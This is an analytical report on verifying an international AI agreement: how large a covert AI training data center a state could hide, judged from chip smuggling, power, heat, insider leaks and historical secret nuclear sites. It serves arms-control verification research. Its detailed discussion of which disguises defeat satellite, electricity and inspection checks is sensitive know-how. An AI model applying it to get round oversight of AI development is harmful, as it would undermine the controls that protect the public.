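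| Smuggled to China, low | 290,000 | 116 MW | 247 MW |
| Smuggled to China, median | 660,000 | 264 MW | 561 MW |
| Smuggled to China, high | 1.6 million | 640 MW | 1,360 MW |
| Plan A, low | 200,000 | 80 MW | 170 MW |
| Plan A, scenario branch | 500,000 | 200 MW | 425 MW |
| Plan A, median | 1.5 million | 600 MW | 1,275 MW |
| Plan A, high | 2.8 million | 1,120 MW | 2,380 MW |

The 0.4 kW column suits the Plan A figures, because most of the world's chips in 2029 will be newer than today's. Even 0.85 kW is too low for the chips that smugglers have already delivered. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI used this to calculate about 1.47 kW of IT power per H100. Epoch AI also estimates 2.08 kW for a B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100e. These figures imply an average of about 1.15 kW per H100e for the mix of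 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the median 660,000 H100e would provide the same computing but draw about 760 MW of IT power, or almost 1 GW for the whole facility.

Every figure in the table is for all hidden sites together, so putting the whole stock in one place is the extreme case. For the Plan A median, a state would have to secretly build a site with slightly more computing capacity than Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, and it would lose the whole stock if inspectors found the site. The alleged 200 MW site would need only 134,000 H100e of the smuggled mix, about a fifth of the median stock, so a shortage of chips doesn't make such a site implausible in China. A 1 GW site would need about 670,000 H100e, or essentially every chip in the median estimate.

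The limit is much tighter for other countries. Two of the three estimates cover only China, which has a large legal stock, its own chip industry and an established black market. An analyst assessing an allegation about a smaller state should ask which sellers could have supplied the chips. At the price in the Supermicro case, 134,000 H100e would cost about $2.4 billion, and Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be up to twice as high. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for the money trail such purchases leave. Baker and colleagues note that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so the records of other suppliers could also reveal a hidden site.

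### Builders, operators and construction time

A hidden site needs people to build and run it, and any of them could reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists AI researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people inspectors could interview. Many of them would know something useful without knowing what the site was for. For example, a technician who had installed chillers in a supposed warehouse could expose it.

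Building a data center usually takes far more people than running it. A gigawatt site can employ thousands of workers at the peak of construction and a few hundred once it is running. Smaller sites need fewer operating staff, but the number doesn't fall in proportion to power, because even a 10 MW site needs guards, electricians and technicians around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces, since they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

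Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing, or from a permit if there is no clear image. It assumes a site starts operating about 150 days after the roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. On a site that takes 18 months to build, the last five would therefore be mostly indoor work, with crews installing racks and connecting the network. Satellite images would show less of the work during those months, but more people would see the chips.

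Chip deliveries could take longer than construction. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought about 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. A government that secured a quarter of that flow would need just over a year to collect 134,000. It would have to store the early chips unused or run them at smaller sites first, and either choice would involve more people.

A state could avoid most of the construction by putting secret chips inside a data center it had declared. Baker and colleagues therefore propose checking that declared data centers have no hidden rooms. The chips would still need staff, but the building would already have technicians, deliveries and a power supply.

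### How the chance of a leak grows

A simple model treats everyone involved as having the same small chance, *p*, of revealing the site in a given year. If the chances are independent, the risk depends on the number of person-years, *n*, meaning the average number of people multiplied by the number of years:

**chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If the alleged 200 MW site averages 600 workers during 18 months of construction and 150 during two years of operation, the total is 900 + 300 = 1,200 person-years. These headcounts are assumptions for illustration, and the other rows scale them with power.

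| Site | Person-years | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 120 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
| 200 MW | 1,200 | 1% | 11% | 70% |
| 1 GW | 6,000 | 6% | 45% | more than 99% |

Building more slowly with a smaller crew doesn't reduce the risk of discovery, because the job still takes about as many person-years and satellites have longer to photograph the site. Three-quarters of the person-years at the 200 MW site come before its chips start running, so a leak is most likely to happen early enough to give warning.

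The table is much less useful for estimating the actual risk. For the same 200 MW site, the estimate ranges from 1% to 70% depending on *p*, and there is little evidence for choosing a value. Known leaks from other secret projects are a biased sample because they exclude projects that never leaked. Leak rates probably also differ greatly between police states and open societies. An analyst who says that a site "would have leaked by now" is assuming a value of *p* and should state it.

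The chances that individual workers will talk are not really independent either. A government can lower them all at once by vetting workers, keeping them on site and telling most of them that they are building something else. A foreign intelligence service can raise them all by offering money or asylum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that whistleblowers will come forward, because states would probably sign such an agreement only if there were widespread concern about AI. That is reasonable for workers chosen at random, but a government would choose people who didn't share the concern or were too frightened to act on it.

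A leak also has to reach someone who believes it. A worker might tell only a relative, or tell inspectors something they can't distinguish from rumor. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, published in *AI Frontiers*, calls people the leakiest part of any security project, but notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. So a large workforce doesn't guarantee that a secret will come out in time.

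Researchers may be easier to track than builders. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and they propose checking that these experts are not working on covert projects. Such checks could help even with small sites, because a 20 MW site needs far fewer electricians than a 1 GW site but may need nearly as many researchers to train a frontier model.

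## Secret industrial sites of the past and how they were found

Governments have hidden large industrial sites before, mostly to make nuclear weapons. Several had a power supply close to the alleged data center's 200 MW, and some had much more. These cases help check the estimates of what a site's electricity use, heat and workers would reveal.

### How a magazine photograph exposed the Soviet grid

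In 1958 the CIA wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union could make. It knew or suspected three atomic sites in the Urals: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. A plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so an estimate of its power use would indicate how much material it made. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how he and a CIA colleague, Charles Reeves, made such an estimate.

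CIA economists were already trying to subtract ordinary consumption from the electricity the Urals generated. Reeves instead tried to trace the power lines to each site. Their managers doubted that either method would work. The Soviet government kept information about electricity there secret, and the only serious descriptions of the whole network were two reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

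That August, Reeves found a photograph of the grid's control room in *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. A diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations, substations and lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off the diagram's edges. Reeves had once run Boston's grid from a similar room, but he doubted that anyone could decipher the diagram, and Lowenhaupt argued with him for days.

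Reeves eventually recognized one station, the Kama hydroelectric plant, because he had seen its unusual arrangement of lines in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications mentioned two 220 kV lines from Kama to a substation at Sverdlovsk, so he could label the other end and work outward. To check his labels, he counted the dots that seemed to represent generators. Two stations had eight and five dots, matching the number of generators British engineers had seen there on a visit in 1957.

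Reeves took five months to fill in the rest, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from reconnaissance balloons showed where power lines cut through the forest.

A Soviet anniversary book described a 102-mile power line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached only Verkh Neyvinsk, so the line had to serve the uranium plant there. A balloon photograph then showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura therefore existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

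Once Reeves knew the generators and the lines, he could calculate how much power reached each site. His estimates of April 1959 were:

| Site | Estimated power | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW | 15% |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW | 30% |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | up to 100 MW | — |

Three months later, a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites, but clouds hid the third, Kyshtym. The estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk proved only about 10% too high, so the plant was using roughly 900 MW.

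Reeves measured sites whose rough locations the CIA already knew, which is easier than finding unknown ones. The Urals grid was also small. A 1961 CIA report put its capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the uranium plant took around 15% of it, while a 1 GW site in China today would use less than 0.1% of the country's electricity. But Reeves looked for substations too large for the nearby towns and a power station without ordinary customers, rather than depending on regional totals. Those clues would also work on a big grid, but they would fail if a data center took over an existing smelter's power supply.

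Measuring a secret plant's power didn't reveal what was happening inside. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* recounts that in 1957 Soviet engineers started a pilot plant at Verkh Neyvinsk for centrifuges, which enrich uranium with far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. They finished a full industrial plant there by 1964, the same year US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. An analyst who knows how much power a data center draws but not which chips it uses has the same problem.

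### Tarmiya's unexplained power supply

Iraq's uranium plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, is the closest match to the alleged 200 MW site. Iraq intended to enrich uranium there in calutrons, which use large electromagnets to separate atoms by weight. Davis and Kay, drawing on their work as UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, reported in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the site had a 175 MW substation and that 132 transformers of 1 MW each stood beside the main building. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives a figure of 150 MW and places the substation several kilometers away.

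A site that draws that much power normally has overhead high-voltage lines leading to it, but Tarmiya got its power through an underground cable. It also had no security fence, because the surrounding area was a closed military zone.

The Yugoslav state company that built the plant didn't know what it was for, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement*. The company worked there from September 1986 to September 1990. Iraqi officials told it that the workshops would make heavy military equipment, which also explained the demand for electricity. Once the company handed over a group of buildings, its staff could no longer enter them.

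During the war, analysts thought that Tarmiya might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant. A US aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. That reaction convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they bombed it heavily.

IAEA inspectors first visited the Iraqi plant in May 1991. Iraq claimed that the plant made transformers, but Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the huge electrical load didn't fit that claim. The team left without an explanation for the load. Around the same time, a defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project, and veterans of the American wartime calutron program studied the inspectors' photographs. On June 28, inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying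 calutron parts. Iraq declared its calutron program on July 7.

The electricity supply was useful evidence only after inspectors got inside. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) describes much smaller mismatches between supply and declared use elsewhere. At the Tuwaitha research center, one building had a 7.4 MW supply, far too large for its declared use. At a nearby workshop, a supply of just over 1 MW and sizable cooling equipment helped disprove the claim that Iraq maintained trucks there. Inspectors on the ground could learn from a supply a hundredth the size of the one analysts had failed to explain from above.

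Analysts missed Tarmiya's purpose largely because they weren't looking for calutrons, which the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major intelligence error. The official account may overstate the surprise, since a researcher on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website says he discovered Iraq's interest in calutrons in 1979. Under an AI agreement, analysts would at least know to look for data centers.

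Tarmiya is weaker evidence that a 200 MW site could be hidden than its substation suggests. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* later confirmed that only 8 of the 70 large separators planned for the main building were running when the war began. If power use was proportional to the number of separators running, that building was drawing about 15 MW. Iraq had concealed the purpose of a large power supply but had barely begun to use it. A data center running at 200 MW would have given off about 13 times as much heat as the building did.

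The case also provides some evidence on how often insiders leak. Davis and Kay estimate that the whole nuclear program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. If a tenth of them knew enough to expose Tarmiya, those 2,700 people would have accumulated about 13,000 person-years between the start of construction and mid-1991. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of each person talking each year, about 13 would have talked. The only leak in Davis and Kay's account came after the war, which suggests a yearly chance closer to 1 in 10,000. This is only a rough guide, since Iraq was a police state and intelligence services may have received tips they ignored or never made public.

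### Zheleznogorsk and Fordow

Zheleznogorsk, a closed Siberian city then known as Krasnoyarsk-26, had three reactors that made plutonium for Soviet weapons. Bellona (2001), an environmental group, puts the reactors and their chemical plant 250 to 300 meters underground. Bukharin dates the start of the project to 1950.

Reactors of this type typically produce well over 1,000 MW of heat each. River water carried the heat away. Even 3,000 MW would warm a river the size of the Yenisei, with a flow of roughly 3,000 cubic meters per second, by only about 0.24°C. But radioactive material from the plant settled in the river's sediment and remained there as evidence.

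Soviet planners had worried about cooling from the beginning. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the atomic project's science director, urged Lavrenti Beria, whose committee ran the project, to move the first plutonium plant to a lake. Cooling towers at the original location would have produced clouds of steam, especially in winter. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many similar lakes.

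Putting the Zheleznogorsk reactors inside a mountain didn't hide everything needed to build and run them. More than 27,000 prisoners were working at the site in 1953, and IPPNW (2023), an international group of physicians, gives a best guess of 65,000 prisoners and 100,000 conscripts in total. A CIA report, since published by the National Security Archive, drew on a source who had worked at the construction site. Photo analysts also used overhead images to map a residential and industrial area about 16 kilometers long.

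According to Bukharin, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center for making bomb material by 1965, including this one. So the plant's purpose stayed secret for at most 15 years, and probably less. But a CIA photographic report on the complex described two industrial sections as unidentified.

Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant built into a mountain near Qom, was much smaller. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA about it and before any centrifuges were running. Construction had begun about three years earlier. Iran designed the plant for around 3,000 centrifuges, which would need roughly 1 MW at a few hundred watts each.

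A 1 MW load is too small to stand out in satellite images or grid records, so Western agencies must have had other leads. Sites below an upper bound based on power can therefore be discovered, but small size still helps the owner. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programs, expects any future attempt to build a bomb to use undeclared sites with a smaller footprint. Fordow's depth did not prevent its discovery, and the United States and Israel bombed it in June 2025.

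### Whether the site or its purpose stayed secret longer

The wartime uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were better hidden from the public than from Soviet spies. People living nearby could see the new city, but most people learned its purpose only in August 1945, when the government announced it after bombing Hiroshima. Soviet spies had penetrated the project long before that. Lowenhaupt's comparison with Verkh Neyvinsk implies that Oak Ridge used about 2,000 MW in the late 1950s. It had expanded greatly since the war, so its wartime demand must have been lower.

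| Site | Power | Main secret | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Under 2,000 MW | Purpose | About 3 years for the public | US announcement |
| Verkh Neyvinsk | About 900 MW | Use of centrifuges | Over 30 years | Disclosure near the end of the Cold War |
| Tarmiya | 150–175 MW supply, mostly unused | Purpose | Nearly 5 years | War, inspections and a defector |
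| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Purpose | At least 12 years | U-2 photographs and later intelligence |
| Zheleznogorsk | Probably over 3,000 MW of heat | Site and purpose | At most 15 years | Images from above and human sources |
| Fordow | About 1 MW | Site | About 3 years | Western intelligence |

Outsiders usually learned that a site existed before they learned its purpose. This happened at Nizhnyaya Tura and Tarmiya, both in the range of 100 to 175 MW. At Verkh Neyvinsk, they knew the site's purpose and power but not what technology it used.

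Analysts had noticed the plant at Tarmiya by early 1991 and understood it by June, so the documented gap is about five months. The actual gap could be much longer, because Davis and Kay don't say when the buildings first appeared in satellite images.

None of these cases involves a site above 100 MW whose existence stayed secret for years from a rival with good satellites. They therefore offer no precedent for a 200 MW building going unnoticed. Tarmiya is a precedent for analysts mistaking such a building for an ordinary factory, although it was using only a small part of its power supply.

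### Why a data center might be easier or harder to hide

Satellites have improved a great deal since most of these sites were built. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that companies now sell daily high-resolution images, but caution that automated detection remains difficult when a state disguises its activities.

Better images should make new construction harder to miss, but they may help less in identifying a site's purpose. The United States had pictures of Tarmiya but misread them. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, an account of early U-2 missions, describes a similar problem. Its author had expected a good photograph of an atomic plant to settle most questions, but interpreting one took months because Soviet engineers had designed their plants differently.

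The list of cases is also biased because it includes only sites that somebody found or that the owner revealed. It leaves out sites that are still secret, which makes hiding look harder than it is. Bukharin mentions institutes and factories for non-nuclear warhead parts, in Moscow and other large cities, that had no distinctive signatures and that the CIA apparently didn't know about in the 1960s. Intelligence agencies may also have found other sites quickly and never said so, which would bias the list in the other direction.

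A data center leaves nothing in the air or water comparable to the radioactive traces that nuclear plants can release. Data centers are also far more common than plutonium reactors, so a secret one is easier to disguise. But its hardware is much harder to obtain. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. Iraq bought about 40 from several companies and copied some of the designs, but few states could copy an advanced AI chip.

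The most important difference may be time. Iraq's plant would have needed about a year of full operation to make enough uranium for one or two bombs. xAI probably trained Grok 3 in about 120 days. If inspectors needed five months to work out the purpose of a suspicious building, as they may have at Tarmiya, a training run as long as Grok 3's could finish first.

### The military complex near Beijing

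A modern case is a military complex in southwest Beijing. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, cites *Financial Times* reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thinks it is probably a protected command center, but suggests it could also house a data center for training advanced AI, perhaps even as its main purpose.

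He argues that the complex has plenty of room, that nobody would question its heavy security, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He also acknowledges that his review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

These arguments show that a data center could fit, which is true of many large military bases. Land area is especially weak evidence, since a 100 MW site might cover four hectares and this complex covers about 600. Webster compares the complex with Meta's planned data center in Louisiana, listed at 92 acres, but 92 acres is 4 million square feet, the floor area Meta announced for the buildings, and the land around them is far larger.

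The lake might not hide much either, because Teague and colleagues expect waste heat to be easiest to see in calm, sheltered water.

Webster adds, reasonably, that a government with a covert AI program would try to conceal the evidence, but concealment explains missing evidence less well for a large site than for a small one. A 10 MW data center could easily share the power and cooling of a large command center, so finding no sign of one would hardly make it less plausible. An air-cooled 300 MW site would need about 2,500 square meters of ventilation outlets, a similar area of intakes, and a very large electricity supply. If specialists searched good images of the complex and found none of these, a 300 MW site there would become much less plausible.

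## Combining the evidence into an upper bound

Finding no large ventilation outlets at the Beijing complex would count heavily against a 300 MW site there, but it would still be one piece of evidence. To estimate the largest site that could stay hidden, an analyst has to combine what satellites, electricity records, chip sales and people would each reveal. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the terms: the country, how long the site must stay hidden, what the searchers can use, and what chance of a miss they will accept.
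2. Work out the largest site that the country's unaccounted-for chips and available electricity could support, and keep the lower figure.
3. For several sizes up to that limit, estimate the chance that each search method would miss the site.
4. Combine those chances, allowing for disguises that defeat several methods at once.
5. Find the size at which the combined chance falls to the accepted level. That size is the upper bound.

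In this worked example, a large industrial state is trying to hide a site from a rival that has satellites and spies but no inspectors. The site has to stay hidden for two years, and the rival will accept a 5% chance of missing it. All sizes are peak facility power.

### Chips and electricity as hard limits

A site can't use more power than its chips and their cooling need, however well it is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a million H100e unaccounted for, and Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. Either stock would draw roughly 1 GW, so chip supply limits a large state's hidden site to about that much power in late 2026.

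Better tracking would lower the upper bound. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly by using the customer records of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million H100e would be about 300,000, which would draw about 335 MW at 0.85 kW each and a PUE of 1.3. The bound depends on the date, however, because 1.5% of the 200 million H100e that the group expects in 2029 would be 3 million, enough for about 1,560 MW even with more efficient chips.

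For a site inside a factory complex, the electricity limit is the power that the complex can give up without an obvious fall in output. If that share is 10%, the 5 GW aluminum plant that Dylan Patel recalled could host a 500 MW data center. This limit is less certain than the one for chips, because both the 10% share and the 5 GW figure are uncertain. If the largest suitable complex used 3 GW, the same share would give a limit of 300 MW.

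A state could avoid the limit by building a new power plant, but satellites could also detect the plant. The example therefore runs up to 1,000 MW, although a site that relies on an existing complex would reach its limit at about 500 MW.

### Multiplying the chances of a miss

If the search methods are independent, the calculation is simple:

**chance of staying hidden = chance that method 1 misses × chance that method 2 misses × …**

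The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. A method "misses" a site if searchers using it don't identify the site as an AI data center, even if they have seen the building.

| Facility power | Satellites miss | Electricity and fuel data miss | People and suppliers reveal nothing | All miss for one year | All miss for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 95% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 85% |
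| 100 MW | 70% | 90% | 90% | 57% | 32% |
| 300 MW | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% | 10% |
| 1,000 MW | 25% | 60% | 60% | 9% | 0.8% |

The satellite column roughly follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who judge that satellites are only partly effective at detecting a concealed site of 100,000 H100e and fail at 10,000 or fewer. The electricity column assumes a high chance of missing the site because a hostile state won't share its data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cautions that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. The column for people and suppliers assumes more leaks than if each worker had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, because it also covers spies and suspicious purchases.

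If we interpolate between the last two rows, the chance of staying hidden for two years falls to 5% at about 420 MW. That would be the upper bound if the methods were independent.

### Disguises that defeat several methods

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite detection and power monitoring as independent, since a data center that looks like a normal building may still draw an abnormal amount of power. That assumption is fair for a data center disguised as a warehouse but fails for one inside a smelter, because the smelter gives an innocent explanation for both the industrial equipment and the electricity.

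*Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. But a good disguise can make several methods miss the same data center. In that case, multiplying the methods' average chances of a miss makes the search look more effective than it is.

Methods that rely on people have a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, but a government that vetted its staff carefully could weaken two of them, whistleblower programs and interviews, at once.

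Suppose the state has a 50% chance of finding a good disguise for its 300 MW site, while each method's average chance of missing the site stays the same.

| Disguise of the 300 MW site | Satellites miss | Electricity and fuel data miss | People and suppliers reveal nothing | All miss for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 95% | 80% | 68% |
| Poor | 10% | 65% | 80% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 80% | 80% | 37% |

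The site has a 37% chance of staying hidden through the first year, compared with 32% if the detection methods were independent. This modest difference grows with time.

Hiding a data center from one detection method can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues note that a state that puts one underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, whose employees could then report it. Other disguises would probably also need more accomplices than an ordinary building. If a good disguise reduced the yearly chance that people and suppliers reveal nothing from 80% to 60%, the 300 MW site's chance of staying hidden for two years would fall from 24% to 13%.

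### Searching for several years

With independent years, the 300 MW site's 32% chance of surviving one year becomes 10% after two and 0.3% after five.

Those figures fall too fast, because a site that survives the first year probably has a good disguise. In the example, 93% of the 300 MW sites that survive the first year have one. Searchers have a 63% chance of finding a site in the first year, but only a 36% chance of finding a surviving one in the second. The site has about a 7% chance of still being hidden after five years.

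The next table applies the same reasoning to all four sizes. With a good disguise, the chance of missing the site, from smallest to largest, is 99%, 95%, 90% and 48% for satellites and 100%, 98%, 95% and 85% for electricity data. The chances for a poor disguise are set so that the averages stay the same. The last column assumes that inspectors visit 1%, 20%, 40% and 80% of such sites each year and that a visit always reveals the truth.

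| Facility power | Hidden after two years if methods are independent | If one disguise affects several methods | With inspections as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| 100 MW | 32% | 41% | 26% |
| 300 MW | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| 1,000 MW | 0.8% | 3% | 0.1% |

Allowing for good disguises raises the upper bound from about 420 MW to 740 MW. Inspections lower it to about 350 MW. They hardly change the chance of finding a 10 MW site, because inspectors would have too many similar buildings to visit.

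### The assumption that matters most

Each row of this table changes one assumption for the 300 MW site and keeps the others the same. The starting point is the 24% chance that the site stays hidden for two years without inspections.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Range tried | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state finds a good disguise | 50% | 10–90% | 5–42% |
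| Length of the search | 2 years | 5 years to 1 year | 7–37% |
| Yearly chance that people and suppliers reveal nothing | 80% | 50–95% | 9–33% |
| Yearly chance that satellites miss a good disguise | 90% | 60–100% | 11–29% |
| Yearly chance that electricity data miss a good disguise | 95% | 80–100% | 17–26% |

The chance of finding a good disguise has the largest effect on the upper bound, which would be about 300 MW if the chance were 10% and about 1,000 MW if it were 90%.

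It is also the assumption with the least evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment is under-investigated and its effects are highly uncertain. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends exercises in which a team looks for ways around a verification system. An exercise that asked analysts to find disguised data centers among real factories would narrow the bound more than better estimates of any other number in the table.

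### What the published studies conclude

Three groups have judged how detectable a covert site or project of a particular size would be. The conversions to facility power use a PUE of 1.3.

| Source | Computing | Facility power | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 5,000 H100s | 8 MW | A state could probably hide it |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000–100,000 H100e | 10–156 MW | Nobody can rule it out, but the upper end is difficult to conceal |
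| Scher and Thiergart | 100,000 H100s | 156 MW | Likely detectable |
| AI Futures Project | 500,000 H100e | 260–550 MW | Very likely to be found |

These conclusions are compatible, since a site can be hard to hide and still impossible to rule out. The AI Futures Project is the most tentative of the three. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it calls its model of covert projects a best guess that further work could improve significantly.

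Scher and Thiergart write that a state could feasibly set up hundreds of megawatts of covert power for a training run spread over many sites. They cite the roughly 500 data centers above 10 MW and the US Navy's 100 or more reactors as evidence that suitable power supplies exist. Their argument supports a large hidden total, which is compatible with a low bound for each site and with their verdict on 100,000 H100s.

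The studies agree that satellites are useful but insufficient. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery as highly feasible, meaning that the technology is ready, not that it would defeat a determined owner. They warn that data centers may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. They also expect that a state could hide the extra cooling that an AI data center needs compared with an ordinary one. Baker and colleagues class satellites as a supplement to their six layers, among the methods that are too limited in scope or that a state could clearly get around. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly warns that a data center could pass for another energy-intensive facility, such as a power plant.

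These verdicts are expert judgments, not results from tests on concealed sites, and the experts have read much of the same work. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten draw on work by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues. The experts' agreement is therefore weaker support than several independent measurements would be.

### Upper bounds for large and small states

Like the worked example, these bounds assume that the owner is trying to hide the site and that a two-year search has a 5% chance of missing it. They apply to late 2026. The small state uses an average of 2 GW of electricity and has one 500 MW industrial complex. "With inspections" means the searchers also have intelligence sources and the right to visit suspect sites.

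| State | Type of concealment | Satellites alone | With inspections | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large industrial | Unnoticed | 100 MW | 75 MW | Past cases and images of construction |
| Large industrial | Misidentified | 500 MW | 300 MW | Electricity limit, then judgment |
| Small | Unnoticed | 20 MW | 10 MW | Judgment |
| Small | Misidentified | 50 MW | 20 MW | Electricity limit, then judgment |

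The 100 MW bound has the most evidence. Even free satellite images can show construction on that scale, and no known secret nuclear site above 100 MW went undetected for years by a rival with good satellites. The bound shouldn't be much lower, because the Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may not recognize buildings at sites of 50 to 100 MW unless they know where to look.

Inspections do little to lower the bound for an unnoticed site in a large country, because inspectors need to know where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes how nuclear inspectors combine tips from national intelligence agencies with their own limited information to identify a suspect site before they investigate it. The reduction from 100 to 75 MW accounts for some extra leads from interviews and records.

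Satellites alone are a poor safeguard against a misidentified site in a large state. Based only on the worked example's satellite figures, a 1,000 MW site would have about a 12% chance of staying hidden for two years, so the electricity limit of 500 MW sets the bound. The 300 MW bound with inspections is the worked example's 350 MW, rounded down because detection is somewhat more likely according to the published verdicts. Neither bound has been tested, and the true values could easily be half or double these.

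A state could also disguise the site as an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data center power goes to non-AI work. Inspections are especially useful against this disguise because inspectors would have a list of buildings to check and could look for AI chips inside. The world has only about 500 data centers above 10 MW, so inspectors could visit them all within a few years if governments allowed it.

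In the small state, a 50 MW site would take 10% of the industrial complex's power and raise national demand by 2.5%. Inspectors could visit every large steady user of electricity, so the bound falls to 20 MW. The two bounds for an unnoticed site are lower because a small country has few enough large construction projects for analysts to examine each one. All four figures would be higher for a country with a larger grid. Britain would fall between the two kinds of state.

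Under these bounds, a claim that a large industrial state is hiding a 200 MW site is credible only if analysts have mistaken the site for something else, and the same claim about the small state is not credible even then.

### Errors that distort the bound

A data center can be missing from a public database without being hidden, and confusing the two is the most common mistake. If every site missing from Epoch AI's catalog were hidden, and those sites used as much power per chip as the listed ones, the world would have about 18 GW of hidden AI data centers.

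Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of applying results from tests on unconcealed sites to concealed ones. For example, they might set the upper bound at 10 MW based on Joshua Clymer's classifier.

Confusing IT power with facility power causes a smaller error, but it can still change the result. At a PUE of 1.3, a site with 90 MW of IT power draws 117 MW in total. Someone who compared the 90 MW with a bound of 100 MW of facility power would wrongly conclude that the site was small enough to go unnoticed.

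Finally, the chance that a site would stay hidden is different from the chance that it exists. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that a state has a secret 300 MW site, and two years of searching find nothing. The worked example gives such a site a 24% chance of staying hidden, so the analyst's belief should fall to:

**(0.10 × 0.24) ÷ (0.10 × 0.24 + 0.90) = 2.6%**

For a 10 MW site, the same search would only reduce the analyst's belief from 10% to 8.7%, because searchers would probably miss a site that small.

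## What a site below the bound could train

Searchers would probably miss a 10 MW site, and how much that matters depends on what its owner could train there. An analyst can estimate the largest run that a site could complete from the number of its chips:

**training FLOP = H100e × operations per second × utilization × seconds**

### From megawatts to FLOP

At 0.85 kW per H100e, which is close to the figure for Colossus 2, a site with 100 MW of IT power holds about 118,000 H100e. One H100e performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, and 40% is a good result. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site performs 118,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations, or about 4 × 10²⁶, which is roughly the training compute of Grok 3.

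At 30% utilization the total would be 3 × 10²⁶. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could raise it to 8 × 10²⁶. The estimate is therefore accurate to within about a factor of two if the number of chips is right.

| IT power | Facility power | H100e, late 2026 | FLOP in 100 days | H100e, early 2028 | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 13 MW | 12,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 22,000 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
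| 100 MW | 130 MW | 118,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 222,000 | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 MW | 390 MW | 353,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 667,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

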